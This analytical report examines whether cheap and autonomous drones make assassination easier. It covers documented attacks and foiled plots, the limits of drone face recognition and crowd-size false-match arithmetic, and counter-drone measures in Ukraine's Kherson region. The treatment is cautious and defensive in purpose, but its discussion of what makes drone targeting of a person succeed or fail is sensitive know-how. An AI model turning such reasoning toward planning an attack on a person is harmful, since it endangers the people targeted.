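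Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, claimed the drone that hit Netanyahu's house in the coastal town of Caesarea in October 2024. Israeli forces shot down two others that had crossed the border with it. Netanyahu and his wife were not at home. An attacker who sends a drone to an address, like one who plants a bomb, has to guess whether the target will be there.

Drones much cheaper than the one that killed Soleimani have killed two officials on the list, both during wars. Mohammed Saleh Tamah, the head of Yemeni military intelligence, died after a Houthi drone exploded over a parade in January 2019. Leontyev's death in Nova Kakhovka in October 2025 is the closest case to a drone assassination of a civilian official. But the town is on the front line, where pilots on both sides attack vehicles and people every day, and whoever killed him may not have known who he was. There appears to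 be no well-documented case of a small drone killing a civilian official away from a war.

A drone attack in Tijuana hit the state prosecutor's heavily protected compound. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* (2026) attributes it to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and describes a single drone, while DroneXL, a drone news site, reports three drones and six damaged vehicles. Neither source names an intended victim, and the attack may have been meant only to frighten the prosecutors.

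### Plots that police stopped

Belgian police arrested several young people in October 2025 over an alleged jihadist plot against De Wever. In *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, Dass (2026) reports that the suspects planned to use a drone and included a student of cybersecurity and a student of defence and security. Dass compares the case with that of Mohamed Al Bared, a British doctoral student in engineering who built a drone to send to Islamic State fighters.

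Dass argues that online manuals and shops are rapidly lowering the technical barriers, but the cases only partly support this. Both the Belgian and the British plots involved people with technical training, which is consistent with armed drones still being hard to make. Turkish police arrested a 14-year-old who had manuals on bombs and drones, but having manuals is far from having a weapon. Dass also notes that most drone plots by lone attackers have failed.

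On 14 June 2026, Trump's eightieth birthday, the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) staged cage fights on the White House lawn in front of thousands of guests. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026) accuses eight men of planning to murder Trump, Vice President JD Vance, Netanyahu, Elon Musk and others at the event. The alleged plan was to use drones to cause a panic that would drive people towards gunmen, who would do most of the killing with rifles. TWZ's *Alleged Plot On White House UFC Fight* (2026) points out that such a plan did not depend on the drones being accurate or doing much damage.

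It is unclear whether the group ever had a working armed drone. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to supply drones, among other things. The Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* describes one man who allegedly conspired to procure and fly them and another who allegedly agreed to produce parts. However, the US attorney in the case, Dominick Gerace, said that the group had amassed weapons and ammunition and was "looking at 3D printers for drones", according to WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026). One member's car broke down on the way to Washington. Court records leave it unclear how close the men came to being able to act (AP, 2026).

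Much of what is public about the plan comes from Tycen Proper, a 19-year-old defendant from Ohio, who spoke to investigators while hospitalized for homicidal thoughts. His lawyer told ABC News that Proper would plead not guilty (*Total of 8 suspects now indicted in alleged plot*, 2026). Accounts of the plan vary, and the Washington Examiner's *Thwarted UFC drone plot underscores ‘warfare literally has come to our streets’* (2026) adds a second group that was to storm the White House gate.

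Proper's mother exposed the plot when she called the police days before the event, worried about her son's gun purchases and online activity. Her call led the FBI to a chat group with at least 23 users. Fein and Vossekuil's research gives reason to expect such warnings whatever the weapon. Arresting one plotter was not enough to stop the plot, though. Prosecutors say that after Proper disappeared from the chat, one of the alleged snipers found someone else to drive him to Washington, and the FBI arrested that man only in July.

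### The reported Iranian plot against Trump

In mid-November 2026 the newspaper Israel Hayom reported that the Mossad had warned the CIA of Iranian plans to kill Trump and senior members of his administration, possibly with explosive drones. The report cites unnamed Israeli and American officials, according to Yeshiva World News' *IRAN THREAT* (2026). *«Моссад» предупредил ЦРУ, что Иран готовит убийство Трампа* (2026), in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, relays Israel Hayom's claim that another Western intelligence agency had confirmed the information. American authorities had not confirmed it when IBTimes UK's *A Plot to Kill Trump From the Sky?* (2026) appeared.

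The evidence for some Iranian threat is stronger than the evidence for the drones. Days earlier, *US Treasury chief Bessent moved from home to military base* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had left home because of Iranian threats, based on three people with knowledge of the matter. A Treasury spokesperson also referred publicly to "the Iranian regime's threats". The article reported nothing about drones in the Iranian plotting and described the severity of the threats to Bessent as unclear.

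Earlier Israeli warnings are a reason to treat the November account with caution. Reuters reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sources* (2026) that Israel had passed on several over the previous year, involving a sniper, a knife attack and a shoulder-launched missile, and that American intelligence officials could not independently verify them. In several cases the CIA had "low confidence" in the Israeli intelligence about Iran. In the November account, by contrast, American agencies had reportedly asked Israel to check information about Iranian plans, so the suspicion may not have started in Israel. But that detail comes from the same unnamed officials as the rest of the account.

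Such warnings also have political effects. Israel Hayom reported that the threats had hardened Trump's position on a deal with Iran, while Israel's embassy denied using intelligence to influence American policy. Russia has twice accused Ukraine of sending drones to attack Vladimir Putin's residences, at the Kremlin in May 2023 and in the Novgorod region in December 2025. Ukraine denied both accusations, and American intelligence reportedly rejected the second. A government at war can gain from accusing its enemy of trying to kill its leader. The Trump warning should therefore count as a reported threat, not a drone attempt, until better evidence appears.

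### How the cases turned out

Excluding the Trump report, there are ten cases. Police stopped the Belgian and White House plots before anyone launched a drone. The other eight attacks went ahead, and four of them killed an official or scientist. Soleimani and Fakhrizadeh were certainly the intended targets. States with large intelligence services killed both men, using weapons that were not cheap. It is unclear whether the attackers specifically targeted Tamah or Leontyev. In the other four attacks, Maduro, al-Kadhimi and Netanyahu survived, and the Tijuana drones had no known individual target.

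So cheap drones have no clear success against a pre-selected public figure, but three clear attempts is a tiny sample. Even at the 30 per cent success rate Jones and Olken found for guns, all three would fail about a third of the time. A better reason to doubt the small drone's record is that two of the three targets were where the attackers expected them.

People chose the target in all of these attacks. Pilots or remote operators controlled most of the weapons to the end, and the Houthi and Hezbollah drones flew to places that people had picked. Software played its largest part in the killing of Fakhrizadeh, but human operators still did the shooting. None of the weapons searched autonomously for a particular person, so these cases are evidence about cheap remote weapons and only indirectly about autonomous ones.

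Intelligence and police work stopped two plots completely. Defences at the scene did less well in the publicly known cases, since defenders shot down some drones but others reached al-Kadhimi's and Netanyahu's houses. This comparison overstates the advantage of police work, because arrests are publicized while a jammed drone may never make the news. Police also stop plots that would have failed anyway, and TWZ notes that many of the plots the FBI breaks up had little chance of being carried out as imagined.

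### Armed groups with drones still shoot

The murders of mayors in Mexico are a difficult case for the view that cheap drones have changed assassination. Semafor, a news site, reported in July 2026 that 14 Mexican mayors had been murdered since President Claudia Sheinbaum took office in October 2024, compared with 26 during her predecessor's six years. That is about eight a year, up from a little over four. Mexico has nearly 2,500 mayors, so each faces a yearly risk of about 0.3 per cent, roughly the risk that national leaders faced at the end of Jones and Olken's data.

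Cartels have flown armed drones since at least 2020, but none of the 14 mayors is publicly known to have died in a drone attack. The latest victim, in the state of Morelos, was shot dead. In November 2025, a 17-year-old with a pistol killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan in Michoacán, at a Day of the Dead celebration, although Manzo had federal and local guards. Investigators linked the murder to the Jalisco cartel, which, according to Brookings, has bombed rural areas of Michoacán from drones and driven out tens of thousands of people. The cartel apparently used a gunman even though it had armed drones in the state.

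One explanation is that the cartels gain little from killing remotely. Mexican courts punish only a small fraction of murders, and a cartel can easily replace a young gunman who dies or goes to prison. Remote weapons would be more useful to attackers in countries where the police usually catch killers, but fewer groups there have experienced drone pilots.

Russia and Ukraine have many drone pilots, but their secret services still rely mainly on guns and bombs, as Ball observed. The same is true of the campaigns against people who make weapons. In December 2024 a gunman near Moscow reportedly killed Mikhail Shatsky, who worked on Russian cruise missiles. In April 2025 a car bomb in Bryansk killed Yevgeny Rytikov, a designer of military electronics. American and German intelligence uncovered a Russian plan in 2024 to kill Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall,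 and press accounts of it did not mention drones.

Distance from the front only partly explains this. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used drones it had smuggled deep into Russia to destroy bombers at several air bases. In December a car bomb killed Lieutenant General Fanil Sarvarov in Moscow, and in February 2026 a gunman shot Alekseyev there. Parked bombers are large and stay where satellite photographs show them, but a general has to be found first. An agent who can get close enough to learn his routine can often plant a bomb too.

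Hiring a stranger also gives the sponsor much of the safety that a drone would. Iran makes long-range attack drones and has supplied them to Russia, but the American criminal cases over its alleged plots against Trump concern murder for hire, according to The Straits Times. States that can use aircraft have little need of a 500-dollar drone. Israel killed the Iranian security chief Ali Larijani and the former foreign minister Kamal Kharazi in airstrikes in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

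People without such resources have made a similar choice. The gunman who wounded Trump in Pennsylvania in July 2024 flew a drone near the site earlier that day but attacked with a rifle. Dass describes other plots in which the drone was only for watching the target, and suggests that a drone probably had the same role in a 2024 plot against Pope Francis in Indonesia.

### Slow adoption or a harder problem

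Defenders of the alarming view can reply that new weapons take time to spread, and that cartel drones were rare until recently. DroneXL gives figures from Mexico's defence ministry, which it takes from Wired en Español:

| Period | Drone attacks by criminal groups |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

The ministry's figures end in mid-2023. If the second half of that year matched the first, attacks more than doubled in both 2022 and 2023. A separate count by an American research centre found only 221 cartel drone incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the ministry recorded 600 in half that time. The two counts must define an incident very differently, so neither is a safe basis for a forecast, but both describe a practice that was almost unknown before 2020.

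Brookings argues that drone assassination is "not yet" widespread in Mexico but is coming soon. It expects cartels to kill officials, businesspeople and journalists from hundreds of kilometres away, with far fewer gunmen. Paul Goldenberg, a policing specialist who also advises a drone company, told the Washington Examiner after the White House arrests that he was surprised only that it hadn't happened sooner.

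None of the 14 Mexican mayors was killed by a drone, but that is too few cases to rule out occasional drone use. If drones had accounted for one in ten killings of mayors, the chance of seeing none in 14 would still be about 23 per cent. If they had accounted for one in five, it would be about 4 per cent, so drones have probably not become a common way to kill Mexican mayors. In most countries, attacks on officials are too rare for the absence of drones to mean much.

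Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for groups that already use drones heavily. The Jalisco cartel had years of practice before Manzo's murder, and Ukraine's security service had more. Both used drones freely against places, vehicles and enemy fighters but relied on people at the scene to kill a specific person. Cartels could bomb a village without knowing who was in it. Brookings concedes that precision is still difficult for criminal groups but argues that they do not need it, because drones are cheap enough to crash into a target. That is true of a drug laboratory, but to kill a particular official, the pilot must also know which car or house the official is in, and more drones do not provide that information.

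## Whether a cheap drone can find one particular person

Software could make up for not knowing where a victim is only if it could, on its own, search an area, distinguish that person from everyone else there, and attack. The second premise is that a cheap drone can do this. The evidence is strong for some of these steps and nearly absent for one.

### Five tasks

| Task | Question to settle | What people supply beforehand | Position in late 2026 |
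|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Where is the drone, and which way is its destination? | A destination | Common in Ukraine, even without satellite signals |
| Detecting a human | Is that shape a person? | Many example pictures of people in general | Works, with frequent misses |
| Tracking | Is this the same shape as a moment ago? | A choice of target | Common, as part of last-mile targeting |
| Identifying an individual | Is this one particular person? | Pictures of that person | Good with fixed cameras nearby, much worse from far off or from the air |
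| Striking | How must the drone steer to hit the shape? | Nothing further | Common, with uneven accuracy |

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can navigate by camera. Ukraine's defence ministry describes algorithms that analyse terrain and landmarks in the camera picture, according to the news site ForUA (2026). The software compares the picture with terrain data loaded before the flight, Euromaidan Press reports in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. This guides the drone to a location that somebody still has to choose.

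Engineers train a detector on many pictures in which people have marked every human figure. The detector learns which outlines and textures go with the marks, then scores each patch of a new picture for how closely it resembles a person. Whoever sets up the system chooses a cut-off score. A lower cut-off catches more people but also more bushes and fence posts. A figure only a few pixels tall leaves little to score, and snow can make a scene look unlike the training pictures. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that software trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks, which are much larger than a person, still missed a good deal that human pilots could see.

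Tracking links the figure in one frame of video with the figure in the next. The program uses the figure's speed and direction to predict where it will appear, then looks there for something similar. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose it when a vehicle drives through shadow. Newer ones recognise the kind of object and can keep following it, as the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains. But a tracker does not identify the person it is following. If a man walks into a crowd and two similar-looking men walk out, the tracker may follow the wrong one without any sign of an error.

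Striking means steering into whatever the tracker has marked. Identification differs from the other four problems because it requires comparing the person in view with stored pictures of one individual. A blurred picture taken from far away is enough to tell a person from a car, but it may not show the details that distinguish two men of similar age and build.

All five tasks have to succeed on the same flight. Suppose, with invented figures and independent failures, that a drone succeeded at each task 90 per cent of the time. It would then complete all five on 59 per cent of flights. If it succeeded at identification only 30 per cent of the time and at each of the other four tasks 95 per cent of the time, it would complete all five on 24 per cent of flights. Perfecting the other four tasks would raise that only to 30 per cent.

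### Hit rates in Ukraine

Yaroslav Azhnyuk runs a Ukrainian company that makes vision modules for FPV drones. The modules cost roughly 70 dollars each, well below the few hundred dollars that last-mile targeting often adds to the price of a drone. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that, according to preliminary results, one brigade using the company's products had raised the share of its drones that hit their targets from 20 to 80 per cent. For a 500-dollar drone, that would cut the cost of each hit from 2,500 dollars to a little over 700, including the module.

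A seller has good reason to cite the brigade with the best results, and the claim comes with no account of which missions it covers or what else the brigade changed in the meantime. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives it some support. CSIS found that hit rates rose from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, and that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Those findings are consistent, since a drone that hits 12 per cent of the time takes about eight tries per hit. However, CSIS drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, so its figure may partly repeat the makers' own claim.

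The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a less impressed Ukrainian drone maker, who had tested machine vision for almost two years and in May 2025 still called it "raw". It had trouble with moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away, whereas CSIS had reported recognition at an average of one kilometre in combat. A drone maker has no obvious reason to exaggerate the technology's faults, so this testimony deserves at least as much weight as Azhnyuk's. The institute also describes combat footage from early 2024 in which a Russian drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

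The technology has improved since then. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested automatic guidance against moving ground targets and recommended six of the seven competing makers for purchase, according to the Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini (2026). As the customer, the ministry has a reason to fail bad products, but passing its test does not establish how often a system hits its target. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range drones.

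So a large rise in hit rates is plausible, even if 80 per cent is an overestimate. The rise is in hits on vehicles, positions and soldiers that a pilot had already found and selected. Much of it comes from overcoming Russian jamming, so autonomy adds less to a piloted drone where nobody is jamming. The shorter training time may matter more to the people who protect public figures. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, where they once needed long hours of flying. That could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, although it doesn't help them find a victim.

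### Drones that choose their own targets

Until recently, informed observers agreed that no drone in Ukraine found and attacked targets entirely on its own. CSIS judged in early 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", mainly because the technology was not good enough. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale, but noted reports that Russia was testing a model that selected its own targets. In autumn 2025 Yuriy Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, told the BBC that a system able to find and destroy targets alone did not exist yet but was close (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). Azhnyuk told the same reporters that thousands of such systems might be in place by the end of 2026. He told the Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but that mass deployment was not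 in sight.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Some of the autonomy that companies advertise is narrower than it sounds. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288* quotes the chief executive of a firm whose software coordinates groups of drones as saying, "You set the target and the drones do the rest." A person chooses the target, and the drones then decide among themselves which of them strikes first.

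Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, apparently in the first months of 2026, and concluded that weapons combining all these abilities did not exist. That conclusion was too strong, given Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the ten drones sent out near Bakhmut in 2024. *New Scientist* published his account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that pilots later flew other drones over the area, and that the Ukrainians concluded from this that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The story rests largely on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy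 wants those rules changed and is building an autonomous system for shooting down drones.

The evidence for the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better, because Ukrainian investigators had wreckage to examine. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), they told The New York Times that the drones in these attacks carried cameras but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and that the group of about six that flew that day sent no radio signals. They said the onboard computers were not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain pictures and find out which kinds of object the software was trained to attack. Ukraine has an interest in showing Russia to be reckless, and the newspaper's photographs do not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, though its reporters saw and photographed two others. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig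 KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Bondar called the computers the best evidence so far that Russia is experimenting with AI of this kind.

The same drone also shows how crude this kind of autonomy can be. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the filling station and blew up beside it. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

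By October 2026 the claims had become stronger. Introducing an interview with the communications director of Azhnyuk's company, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) recalled that soldiers of one brigade had said their drones could pick out a specific target from a whole database, lock on and hit it, with or without a pilot. "Specific" here most likely refers to a type of equipment, and nothing in the account suggests a database of people. That month Radio Svoboda (2026), the Ukrainian service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, ran a headline that translates as "Found, hit. Already without an operator". But the quotation below it describes software that helps a pilot by spotting a target a kilometre away, before the pilot can, and putting a square around it.

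In the newest report, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Kryzhanivska (2026) writes that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that guide themselves, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target with no operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, sensibly estimates that such weapons had not come to dominate the battlefield by September, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

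These reports show that drones which search by themselves exist, have killed people, and are moving from trials into regular use, more visibly on the Russian side. The 2025 judgments that full autonomy is out of reach are now out of date. But every documented case concerns a category of target. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who examines captured drones, described the instruction as flying a given way and attacking the first warehouse that comes into view. That works when any warehouse will do, but an assassination usually requires finding one particular person.

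The software's categories are also coarse when the target is human. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software could distinguish a tank from a human but that nobody had worked out how to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, "or even a soldier and a civilian". The footage available for training came mostly from cheap analogue cameras. A Ukrainian company that makes remotely controlled machine guns leaves out automatic fire because the two armies may wear the same uniform, its representative told the BBC. This is only indirect evidence about identifying a particular person, since a machine could in principle match a face without determining which side the person is on. But if the pictures are too poor to show a uniform, they are also too poor to show a face.

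### Recognising one individual

Face recognition has become far more accurate under good conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the standard tests. In 2018 it found that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2 per cent of searches through millions of police-style portraits, down from 4 per cent in 2014. The common belief that a machine can recognise anybody comes from these figures.

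Face recognition is less accurate outside a photo studio. For an evaluation published in 2017, NIST ran recognition software on video of people who were not posing for the camera. The best program identified about 94 per cent of passengers walking through a boarding gate. At a sports venue, the best result ranged from 36 to 87 per cent, depending on where the camera was. The software is better now, but the people and the building were the same for each camera at the venue, so the range shows how much camera position can matter.

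The British police scan crowds for wanted people, so their record is a fair guide to searching for a face among strangers. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the South Wales force's system produced 2,470 possible matches, of which 2,297 were wrong. The National Physical Laboratory tested a much improved version in 2023. At the recommended setting, it caught 89 per cent of the people it should have and raised a false alarm for about one passer-by in 6,000 while looking for 10,000 faces at once. A search for a single face would raise far fewer false alarms. Police cameras, though, are fixed, close to the crowd and roughly level with it.

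Recognising a person from the air is harder because the face is small, the camera looks down on hair and hats, and both the drone and the person move. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, thought the problem hard enough to fund a programme on recognising people from drones, from towers and over long distances. In 2025 a team at Michigan State University reported on the second version of a system it had built for the programme. When set to wrongly accept one stranger in a thousand, it correctly verified 34 percentage points more people than the first version, published two years earlier. The first version must therefore have failed on at least a third of the people it should have verified.

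Well-funded specialists, using computers that no cheap drone carries, recently missed a large share of people in tests made for the purpose. But they also improved very quickly, so the present error rates may not hold for a decade. Public figures are at a further disadvantage because anyone can find hundreds of good photographs of them.

Average error rates also don't show which people get mistaken for each other. NIST found in 2019 that many face recognition programs were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people from some ethnic groups than from others. Relatives also look more alike than strangers do, so a system that seems reliable on average could be quite unreliable in the target's family home.

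People make these mistakes too, even with advanced equipment. On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours with large surveillance drones, decided that its driver was a terrorist and fired a missile. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid group. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The analysts never lost track of the car, but they were wrong about who was driving it.

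There appears to be no public record of a small drone autonomously finding and attacking a chosen person by recognising them. The nearest case is the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in which software reportedly confirmed his face, but the attackers had already placed the gun beside the road he took.

### How the size of the crowd changes the odds

A simple example shows why the waiting mattered more than the software. Suppose a matching program recognises the right person 80 per cent of the time and wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000. These rates are invented, but they are plausible compared with published ones.

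If 50,000 people pass the camera and the target is among them, the program will produce on average 0.8 correct matches and five false ones. The chance that any given match is the right person is 0.8 divided by 5.8, or about 14 per cent. If the same program scans only 100 people, including the target, it will produce on average 0.8 correct matches and about 0.01 false ones, so a match is right about 99 per cent of the time.

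| Invented case | Correct matches expected | False matches expected | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 people, target certainly among them | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |
| 100 people, target certainly among them | 0.8 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 50,000 people, target there one day in ten | 0.08 | 5 | under 2% |
| 100 people, target there one day in ten | 0.08 | 0.01 | 89% |

The last two rows account for the possibility that the target is absent. On most days, every match in the large crowd would be a stranger. This uncertainty reduces the reliability of a match less in the small group, but the target would be absent on nine visits in ten.

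The result depends on the false-match rate, which has been falling. If the program wrongly matched only one stranger in a million, a match would be right 94 per cent of the time in the crowd of 50,000 and 44 per cent of the time among a million people. Better recognition therefore reduces the protection a crowd gives, and in a few years the first row of the table may greatly understate the risk.

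But the arithmetic holds only if the camera gets a usable view of everybody, which a small drone cannot provide. Its battery lasts for minutes, and most people in a city are inside buildings or vehicles. To search a city for one face, an attacker would need something more like a permanent surveillance network than a drone. Simon Ball argues that only states can build that sort of apparatus, and a state that controls the street cameras already has much of it. Dissidents living under such a government have more to fear from recognition than a minister in a democracy does, and their government seldom needs a drone to reach them.

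The Kyiv Independent describes a demonstration in western Ukraine that supports the same conclusion. A cheap strike drone used its own software and camera to find one particular practice target, though it lost its way for some 20 minutes when rain blurred the lens. It could search for that target only because a million-dollar reconnaissance aircraft had just photographed it from every side and passed on the pictures, so finding the target was the expensive part of the job.

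False matches deter only an attacker who minds killing the wrong person, or who fears that a first mistake will put the real target on guard. A state that wants to be able to deny a killing probably has both concerns. A group that bombs markets may have neither, so it could still use a drone that identifies people poorly, though the weapon would be less efficient and would kill strangers.

### Secrecy about a person's whereabouts

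Recognition software works best when an attacker already knows where the victim will be, and so needs it least. Someone who knows that a judge will leave a certain house at eight in the morning has no use for software that can pick a face out of 50,000. In that situation, a drone lets the attacker stay farther away and perhaps do without a radio link. The second premise is therefore weak in the version that frightens people most, where a drone is released over a city with a photograph in its memory. It is much stronger in a more modest version, where people find the victim and the drone only completes the attack.

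Keeping a person's location private therefore protects them, and this protection does not depend on how good the drones become. If an attacker has to search a district instead of a doorstep, the drone encounters more strangers, the target is more likely to be absent, and the search takes longer, which gives the police more chances to notice. Protective services have always kept movements secret for such reasons. Secrecy now hinders drones as well as gunmen, and people without guards can sometimes afford it.

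A home address is the obvious starting point for finding a particular person. Court filings in the case of Melissa Hortman, the murdered Minnesota legislator, describe a notebook in which the accused man had listed websites for finding people's addresses. Since the attack on Judge Salas's family, several American states and the federal government have restricted publishing some officials' addresses.

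People whose work is public cannot keep all their movements secret, and secrecy makes that work harder. A legislator has to hold meetings that constituents can find, a trial has a set date and courtroom, and a mayor who never appears at the Saturday market will probably lose the next election. Maduro's attackers needed only the programme of a parade to know where he would be. During such events the target's location is public, and safety depends on whether anyone can stop the drone.

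## How Ukraine and Russia stop small drones

The third premise is that defence cannot keep pace with cheap drones at a bearable cost. The war in Ukraine is the largest test of this, because both armies attack each other's soldiers, vehicles and supply roads with small drones every day, and both have had to find ways to stop them. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Ukrainian officials have put the drones' share of Russian casualties as high as 80 per cent. Watling and Reynolds also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets, but the drones still do this much damage because Ukraine can afford to lose most of them.

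### Jamming, nets and guns

Radio jamming was the first defence both armies used widely against small drones. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video, so the pilot loses control of the drone or sight of the target. It affects every drone within range that uses those frequencies, so it can stop additional drones at no extra cost.

In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot and need no radio, and Ukrainian units later did the same. Oleksandr Prokudin, governor of the front-line region of Kherson, acknowledged that jamming did not affect these drones, according to NikVesti, a news site in southern Ukraine. Last-mile targeting also makes jamming less useful. Jammers still have some use because fibre adds weight and cost, and many drones on both sides still depend on radio.

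Nets work the same way however the pilot controls the drone. Crews hang mesh on poles to form a tunnel over a road, and a drone that hits the mesh gets stuck or explodes some distance from the traffic. Prokudin said that crews removed drones from the nets every day, according to Ukrinform's *Three-tier system to defend against Russian drones built in Kherson region*. He also told MOST, a Kherson news site, that no drone had yet flown through the net tunnels. He has spent heavily on nets, so he has a reason to praise them. London Loves Business' *How Kherson is building a 200km sky shield against Russia's drone lab* reports that drones destroyed at least 230 civilian vehicles in the region in April 2026, nearly eight a day. Both accounts could be true if most of those vehicles were on uncovered roads.

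Ukraine had put anti-drone protection over 207 kilometres of road in the Kherson region by June 2026, according to *In the Kherson region, over 207 km of anti-drone protection* (Rozgon, 2026). A Russian serviceman said his side was protecting about 200 kilometres of road across the Dnipro River, with anti-drone corridors where drones were most active and posts where soldiers watch the sky, according to the Russian state media report *Группировка "Днепр" защитила от дронов 200 км дорог в Херсонской области* (Миронов, 2026). Nets protect only what is under them, and a regional official said it was impossible to cover all of Kherson, Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front* reports.

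When a drone gets past the jammers, soldiers try to shoot it down. Soldiers carry shotguns, and gun crews in trucks, which Ukraine calls mobile fire groups, go where they expect drones. In November 2025 commanders showed the President of Ukraine how these groups worked with a joint jamming centre to defend Kherson. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres in about seven seconds, so somebody must already be watching the right part of the sky with a loaded gun.

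### Interceptors, decoys and shelter

Interceptor drones, which ram another drone or explode beside it, became common later. Ukraine uses them mostly against reconnaissance drones and the large attack drones that Russia sends at its cities. These fly for hours, so radar and microphones can pick them up long before they arrive. On one night in late November 2026, Ukraine's air force stopped 141 of 162 such drones (87 per cent) by all methods combined, according to *At least 9 reported killed across Ukraine* (Kullab, 2026). An FPV drone gives much less warning because its pilot usually launches it from a few kilometres away.

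Both armies also set out decoys, such as wooden guns and inflatable vehicles. A decoy is useful if it costs less than the drone that hits it, or if it keeps a pilot busy while the real gun moves. Pilots get better at recognising decoys, so armies have to keep improving them. Decoys may matter more against drones that pick their own targets by category. In October 2026, the communications director of Yaroslav Azhnyuk's guidance company discussed decoys with LB.ua, along with why jamming may lose its effect.

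Drones have made soldiers dig in and spread out much more than they already did. Troops near the front live underground, move in twos and threes, and often walk the last few kilometres because a truck would attract attention. Bad weather makes it safer to move. These habits protect against every kind of small drone, whether or not it uses radio, but an army that stays underground in small groups has trouble massing for an attack or evacuating its wounded.

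### How many drones get through, and at what cost

Kherson's officials publish unusually regular figures on small drones. Russia used 97,000 attack drones against the region in 2025, according to *Three-level system of protection against Russian drones has been created*, on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net. Prokudin told Ukrinform that the defenders destroyed 93,000. The figures for 2026 come from MOST, London Loves Business and Ukrinform's *Херсонщину за тиждень атакували понад 5,6 тисячі російських дронів*. The last column is calculated from these figures.

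| Period | Drones sent at the Kherson region | Share stopped | Drones not stopped, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 97,000 | 96% | about 75 |
| One week in early 2026 | about 1,970 | 96% | about 80 |
| January to April 2026 | 58,000 | 95% | about 175 |
| First week of June 2026 | 5,600 | 93% | about 390 |

The share of drones that defenders stopped fell by only three percentage points, but five times as many got through each week because Russia sent so many more. By late October, Prokudin cited up to 6,500 drone strikes a week, according to *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026).

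These percentages are probably too high. They come from officials who want to reassure residents and who may count drones that failed by themselves as stopped. They are far above the 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian drones that Watling and Reynolds thought failed. Part of the gap may be real, since drones aimed at Kherson have to cross a wide river, which probably gives the defenders warning. Jamming still seems to work on many drones there, since it is hard to see how guns and nets alone could stop more than 700 a day.

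The cost of stopping a drone depends heavily on the method, and in a few years Ukraine cut it from far more than the price of the drone to less. One of Russia's long-range attack drones costs perhaps 35,000 dollars, and a shoulder-launched missile costs about 480,000, nearly fourteen times as much. Press reports usually price interceptor drones at 1,000 to 5,000 dollars. If each costs 3,000 dollars and it takes three to bring down one attacker, the defender spends 9,000 dollars, about a quarter of what the attacker spent.

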